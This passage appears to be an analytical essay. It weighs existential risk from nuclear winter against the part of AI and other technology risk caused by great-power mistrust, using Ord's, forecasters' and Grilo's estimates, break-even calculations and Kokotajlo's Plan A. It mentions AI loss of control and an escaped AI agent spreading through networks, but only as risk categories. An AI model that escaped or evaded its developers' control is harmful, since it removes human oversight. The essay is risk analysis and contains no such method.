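| Figures | D | R | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, with AI as the only technology | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Ord, with AI and engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 13% | 0.8% |
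| 80,000 Hours for nuclear war, Ord for AI | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, AI only | 0.074% | 0.38% | 19% |
| Experts, 2022, AI only | 0.55% | 3% | 18% |
| A sceptic who thinks R is no higher than D | 0.1% | 0.1% or less | 100% or more |

On Ord's figures, if mistrust accounts for one hundredth of the risk from AI, it adds as much risk through AI as nuclear war poses. Ord gets his 10% for AI from a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. If lower mistrust cut the 20% to 19.8%, that would reduce risk by as much as eliminating nuclear war.

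For the sceptic, by contrast, nuclear winter must be at least as dangerous as the technology pathway, however strongly rivalry affects safety, because f cannot be more than 100%.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' risk estimates were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war, so both groups' estimates require an f of nearly a fifth. This agreement may not be a coincidence, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. A general tendency to optimism or pessimism affects both D and R, so it partly cancels out when one is divided by the other.

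### Why the nuclear figures are too high for D

Participants in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, which includes more than nuclear winter after a great power war. The war could be between India and Pakistan, for example, and survivors might die from fallout, lawlessness or the loss of industry instead of winter. If half of the estimated risk comes from great power war, as Clare guesses, and half of that comes through winter, the superforecasters' D falls from 0.074% to about 0.02%. Their break-even f then drops from 19% to 5%, and the experts' drops by the same factor.

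The tournament's extinction figures also err in the other direction. They leave out permanent collapse, which belongs in D, and they leave out AI disasters that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship run with AI, which belong in R. It is hard to say which omission is larger, but a lasting loss of control over the future seems easier to imagine with AI than after a famine, so correcting both would probably lower the break-even value further.

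Other estimates of nuclear risk are far lower than Ord's. One by Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), which the Forecasting Research Institute sets beside its own results, is 0.005% by 2115. The lowest comes from Vasco Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024), which puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Grilo multiplies three numbers:

- a 1.31% chance per year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war
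- a 4.22% chance that the world then can't produce enough food for everyone, even if people share it equally
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage causes extinction

The product is about 6 in 10 billion. He then averages it, on a logarithmic scale, with a much lower figure he derives from the death tolls of past wars.

The first two numbers are not especially low, since together they imply about a 5% chance per century of a worldwide food shortage. The final estimate is extremely low because of the third number and the averaging. If Grilo had put the chance that a shortage causes extinction at 1% instead of one in a million, and had skipped the averaging, the risk would be about 0.05% per century, close to the superforecasters' figure.

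Nobody can measure that third number. Grilo concedes that people should be sceptical of any model that produces such tiny risks. He also leaves out the risk of extinction long after a collapse. He thinks a worldwide collapse is very unlikely, partly because even the largest first strike, by Russia, could destroy an area equal to only 3.4% of the world's urban land. If a collapse did happen, he guesses a full recovery would be extremely likely.

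If Grilo is even roughly right, D is so small that almost any positive value of f makes the technology pathway the larger risk. The comparison would then depend only on whether rivalry makes technology more dangerous at all.

### How much to trust the technology figures

Estimates of R vary even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts p(doom), the chance that AI ends in disaster, at zero, while Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts it at about 50% and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. As of March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. This covers all causes, so the part due to technology must be lower. With Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, the break-even f would be at least 2%.

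Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss a 10%, 20% or higher chance of catastrophe.

Discussion has done little to bring the estimates together. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then arranged a closer debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the debate closed about 1 percentage point of a 20-point gap. But the groups were much closer about the next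 thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the worried group giving 40%. Part of their dispute may therefore be about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

The age of the forecasts therefore matters, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who gave AI a low risk mainly because they thought advanced AI was far away should now give a higher one. If they raise R tenfold and leave D unchanged, the break-even value of f falls to a tenth of what it was.

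There are also good reasons to think high estimates of R are too high. In a public survey by the institute, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could change R a lot.

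Another reason is the optimizer's curse, which *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies to lists of threats. Suppose ten threats are equally dangerous, and someone's estimate for each is typically too high or too low by a factor of 3. The threat at the top of the list is probably there because its estimate has a large upward error. If the errors are random, the top estimate will typically be about 5 times too high. With errors of a factor of 10, it will typically be about 30 times too high.

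AI is at the top of Ord's list, and he says each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. Dividing his 10% estimate for AI by 5 gives an R of 2% and a break-even f of 5%, and dividing it by 30 gives a break-even f of 30%. If the estimate were 50,000 times too high, the risk from AI would be far below that from nuclear war, and the sceptic's row of the table would apply. The correction assumes that the threats are about equally dangerous to begin with, which is a strong assumption when one of the technologies is advancing much faster than the others.

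*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that nobody should base policy on such forecasts. That is a reasonable objection to treating any figure in the table as a measurement, but the formula still shows which conclusions follow from which beliefs. For example, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and still thinks nuclear winter is the greater danger from rivalry must believe that mistrust has almost no effect on how safe AI is.

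### What the evidence suggests about f

No one has measured f, but it helps to break it into two parts. Let a be the fraction of R that people could remove with more time, care and cooperation. Let b be the fraction of this extra safety that lower mistrust between governments would actually bring about. Then, leaving aside any benefits of rivalry,

f = a × b

If a is 50% and b is 20%, f is 10%. If a is 20% and b is 5%, f is 1%.

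The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks *a* is large. His team wrote Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that he considers loss of control more likely than not in a race, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If "more likely than not" means 60%, and loss of control amounts to a total catastrophe, the plan removes three quarters of the risk. But Plan A does much more than reduce mistrust, since it also restrains companies, publishes their research and spreads AI among many developers.

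Someone could also believe that AI is very dangerous but that a is close to zero. For instance, if superintelligence is impossible to control and people will build it sooner or later, extra care only delays the disaster. R would then be very large, but the risk from the technology pathway would be small.

The evidence on b is mixed. Commercial competition would continue even if the governments trusted each other, which lowers b, but rivalry may also be preventing regulation, which would raise it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the United States could gain some of the extra safety without trusting China, and b is lower than it seems.

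Ord's estimates also imply a value for f. He attributes about 1.7 points of risk to great power war, but only 0.1 points to all nuclear war, so at least 1.6 points must come from other catastrophes, mostly from technology. That is 9–10% of the non-nuclear risk, or about 5% if his tenth is closer to a single percentage point, as he suggested in the interview. Either figure is well above his break-even value of 1%. But his button removes wars as well as mistrust, and his answer is a guess about how much rivalry matters, so it is not independent evidence.

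The historical cases also support a positive f, though they cannot show how large it is. Mistrust helped to start the hydrogen bomb and Soviet biological weapons programmes, but ambition, secrecy and poor management also shaped them. An f of several per cent seems plausible for AI, because even a modest effect would put f above 1%, while an f of 19% would require rivalry to be one of the main causes of the danger.

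### How rivalry could make technology safer

All of this assumes that rivalry does more harm than good. Clare doubted this because the defences that frightened states build may also stop accidents, and because governments that try different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. If these benefits outweigh the harms, f is negative, and reducing mistrust would make technology more dangerous.

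Whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk can depend on a small difference in how well defences work. Suppose that in a world of low mistrust there is a 2% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 0.2%. Suppose also that rivalry raises the chance of an escape to 3%, because more laboratories work on weapons, but leads governments to stockpile masks and develop vaccines quickly. If these measures cut the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe to 6%, the risk falls to 0.18%, and f is about −11%. If they cut it only to 8%, the risk rises to 0.24%, and f is about 17%.

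The Soviet biological programme counts against the argument about defences, because its scientists were trying to make pathogens that defeated vaccines and antibiotics. A weapon is of little use if a rival can easily defend against it, so military competition encourages attackers to get around each new defence. The argument seems stronger for computer security, because a country that protects its networks against foreign hackers also makes it harder for an escaped AI agent to spread. But better network security does little to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended.

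Whether it helps for countries to adopt different policies depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose four great powers each have a 10% chance of choosing a disastrous policy.

- If they all follow one shared policy, the chance of disaster is 10%.
- If they choose independently and humanity survives as long as one of them gets it right, the chance is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.
- If they choose independently and one failure is enough to destroy everyone, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

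It helps for countries to have different policies in a famine or an ordinary pandemic, because a country that chose well can survive and help the others. An AI system that nobody can control, or a pathogen that spreads everywhere, is closer to a case where one country's failure harms every country. For the technologies that dominate R, different policies could add to the danger, unless governments learn from each other's smaller failures in time.

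Rivalry more clearly helps to prevent lock-in, an existential catastrophe in which a single regime imposes its values on the world for ever. This would be hard to do while other great powers could resist. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Clare quotes, sees movement towards world government as the great political danger for this reason. Clare thinks a permanent global lock-in after a war is very unlikely. Someone who thinks lock-in is a large part of the risk from AI should use a lower f, because the reduced risk of tyranny would offset some of the accident risk that rivalry adds.

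These benefits matter most to people whose break-even value is already high. With Ord's figures, the harm from rivalry has to exceed the benefit by only 1% of the risk from AI.

### Counting mistrust only once

Mistrust also makes nuclear war more likely, so lowering it would reduce both D and R. Let g be the fraction of D that would disappear if mistrust were low. The total contribution of mistrust is then

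f × R + g × D

Suppose f is 5% and g is 50%. The results are very different for Ord and for the superforecasters:

| | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, D | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Technology pathway, f × R | 0.5% | 0.019% |
| Part of D due to mistrust, g × D | 0.05% | 0.037% |
| Total contribution of mistrust | 0.55% | 0.056% |

The fair comparison between unsafe technology and nuclear winter is 0.5% against 0.1% for Ord, and 0.019% against 0.074% for the superforecasters. Ord's 0.55% figure is not used here because it includes 0.05% from nuclear winter. The danger from both pathways together is 0.6% on his estimates, since adding 0.55% and 0.1% would count that 0.05% twice.

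With the figures in the superforecasters' column, two thirds of the benefit of reducing mistrust would come from a lower risk of nuclear war. Someone with a low estimate of R might therefore still care a great deal about relations between the great powers, but mainly because of nuclear war rather than unsafe technology.

Some catastrophes could belong to either pathway. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what his 10% for "unaligned AI" includes. One possibility he lists is that AI destabilises nuclear strategy without any system turning against its developers. If that led to a nuclear winter, the same deaths could be counted in both D and R. The simplest rule is to count each catastrophe by its final cause, so a nuclear winter belongs in D even if an AI system's mistake started the war.

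### Which pathway would kill more people

One risk can be less likely than another to cause an existential catastrophe but still kill more people on average. Most nuclear wars would leave billions of survivors, so they add little to existential risk, but they could still kill hundreds of millions.

In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.074% chance of extinction. With a population of 8 billion, and exactly a tenth of people dying in each disaster short of extinction, the expected number of deaths is:

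0.00074 × 8 billion + (0.04 − 0.00074) × 0.8 billion ≈ 37 million

The same calculation with the nuclear experts' figures of 8% and 0.55% gives about 104 million. For comparison, the risk of extinction from AI comes to 30 million expected deaths for the superforecasters and 240 million for the experts. The technology pathway is responsible only for the fraction f of these:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI extinction, all causes | AI extinction due to mistrust, if f is 5% |
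|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 37 million | 30 million | 1.5 million |
| Experts | 104 million | 240 million | 12 million |

These figures leave out AI disasters that most people would survive. Including them would change the result only if it made the AI totals several times larger. The nuclear column includes deaths from bombs and from wars between smaller powers, but it also uses the lowest death toll that would count as a disaster. In the famine models, a large war usually kills more than a tenth of humanity.

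The answer can change with Ord's figures. If his 10% for AI referred only to extinction, expected deaths would be 800 million. With an f of 5%, mistrust would account for 40 million of those, about the same as the superforecasters' nuclear total. Some of his AI catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless, so the true death figures would be lower.

Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century could therefore reasonably worry more about nuclear war, even if they believe unsafe technology is the greater existential risk. Counting future generations gives more weight to the risk from unsafe technology, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might otherwise have lived. Grilo argues that governments and donors should judge preparations for nuclear war by the lives they save for the money spent, as they would a health programme, rather than by their effect on the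 risk of extinction.

### Where effort would help more

The best risk to work on depends on how hard each one is to reduce, as well as how large it is. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare guesses that it is at least 10 times harder to reduce the chance of conflict by a given amount than to reduce a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. Reducing conflict would help with five dangers: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and other future technologies. With five times the benefit and ten times the difficulty, working on conflict would be half as effective. He concludes that most people should work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at improving great power relations. He calls the calculation very rough.

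The figures in the earlier table give a more detailed version. Suppose the same effort that removes 1% of a specific risk removes only 0.1% of mistrust. The relative benefits are then R for work on AI safety, D for work on nuclear winter, and a tenth of the total contribution of mistrust for work on great power relations:

| Work on | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 0.38 |
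| Nuclear winter | 0.1 | 0.074 |
| Mistrust between great powers | 0.055 | 0.0056 |

With Ord's figures, the technology pathway is five times as dangerous as nuclear winter, yet working on mistrust does about half as much good as working on nuclear winter. Working on mistrust would do more good than working on nuclear winter if mistrust were only 5 times harder to reduce. It would still do far less good than working on AI safety, because mistrust accounts for only a small part of the risk from AI, while direct safety work can address all of it. The comparison assumes that AI and nuclear winter are equally easy to reduce, which Clare does not claim.

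Clare also estimated that about 13,000 people, mostly in the American government, were working on the most relevant parts of great power relations, and perhaps two or three times as many worldwide. At the time, about 400 people worked on existential risks from AI. An extra person usually achieves more in a smaller field, although the number working on AI has probably grown a lot since.

It is also hard to know which policies would help. Clare notes that researchers disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works. Larger nuclear arsenals may make a great power war less likely but worse if it happens. Cutting a country's military budget might calm its rivals, but it might also let a more dangerous state win a later war. There is less doubt that making an AI system easier to control would help, although safety research can also encourage states to use a technology sooner.

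The case for working on rivalry is stronger if the aim is a particular agreement rather than better relations in general. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. If the plan would cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 15%, making an agreement one percentage point more likely would lower existential risk by 0.45 percentage points. That is more than four times Ord's estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war. Someone with the superforecasters' view of AI would expect less than a hundredth of that benefit.

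Part of this work is technical. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Plan A estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers can develop this equipment before the two governments trust each other, and it would make an agreement possible with less trust. Clare similarly recommends combining knowledge of foreign policy with expertise in AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons, rather than working on great power relations in general.
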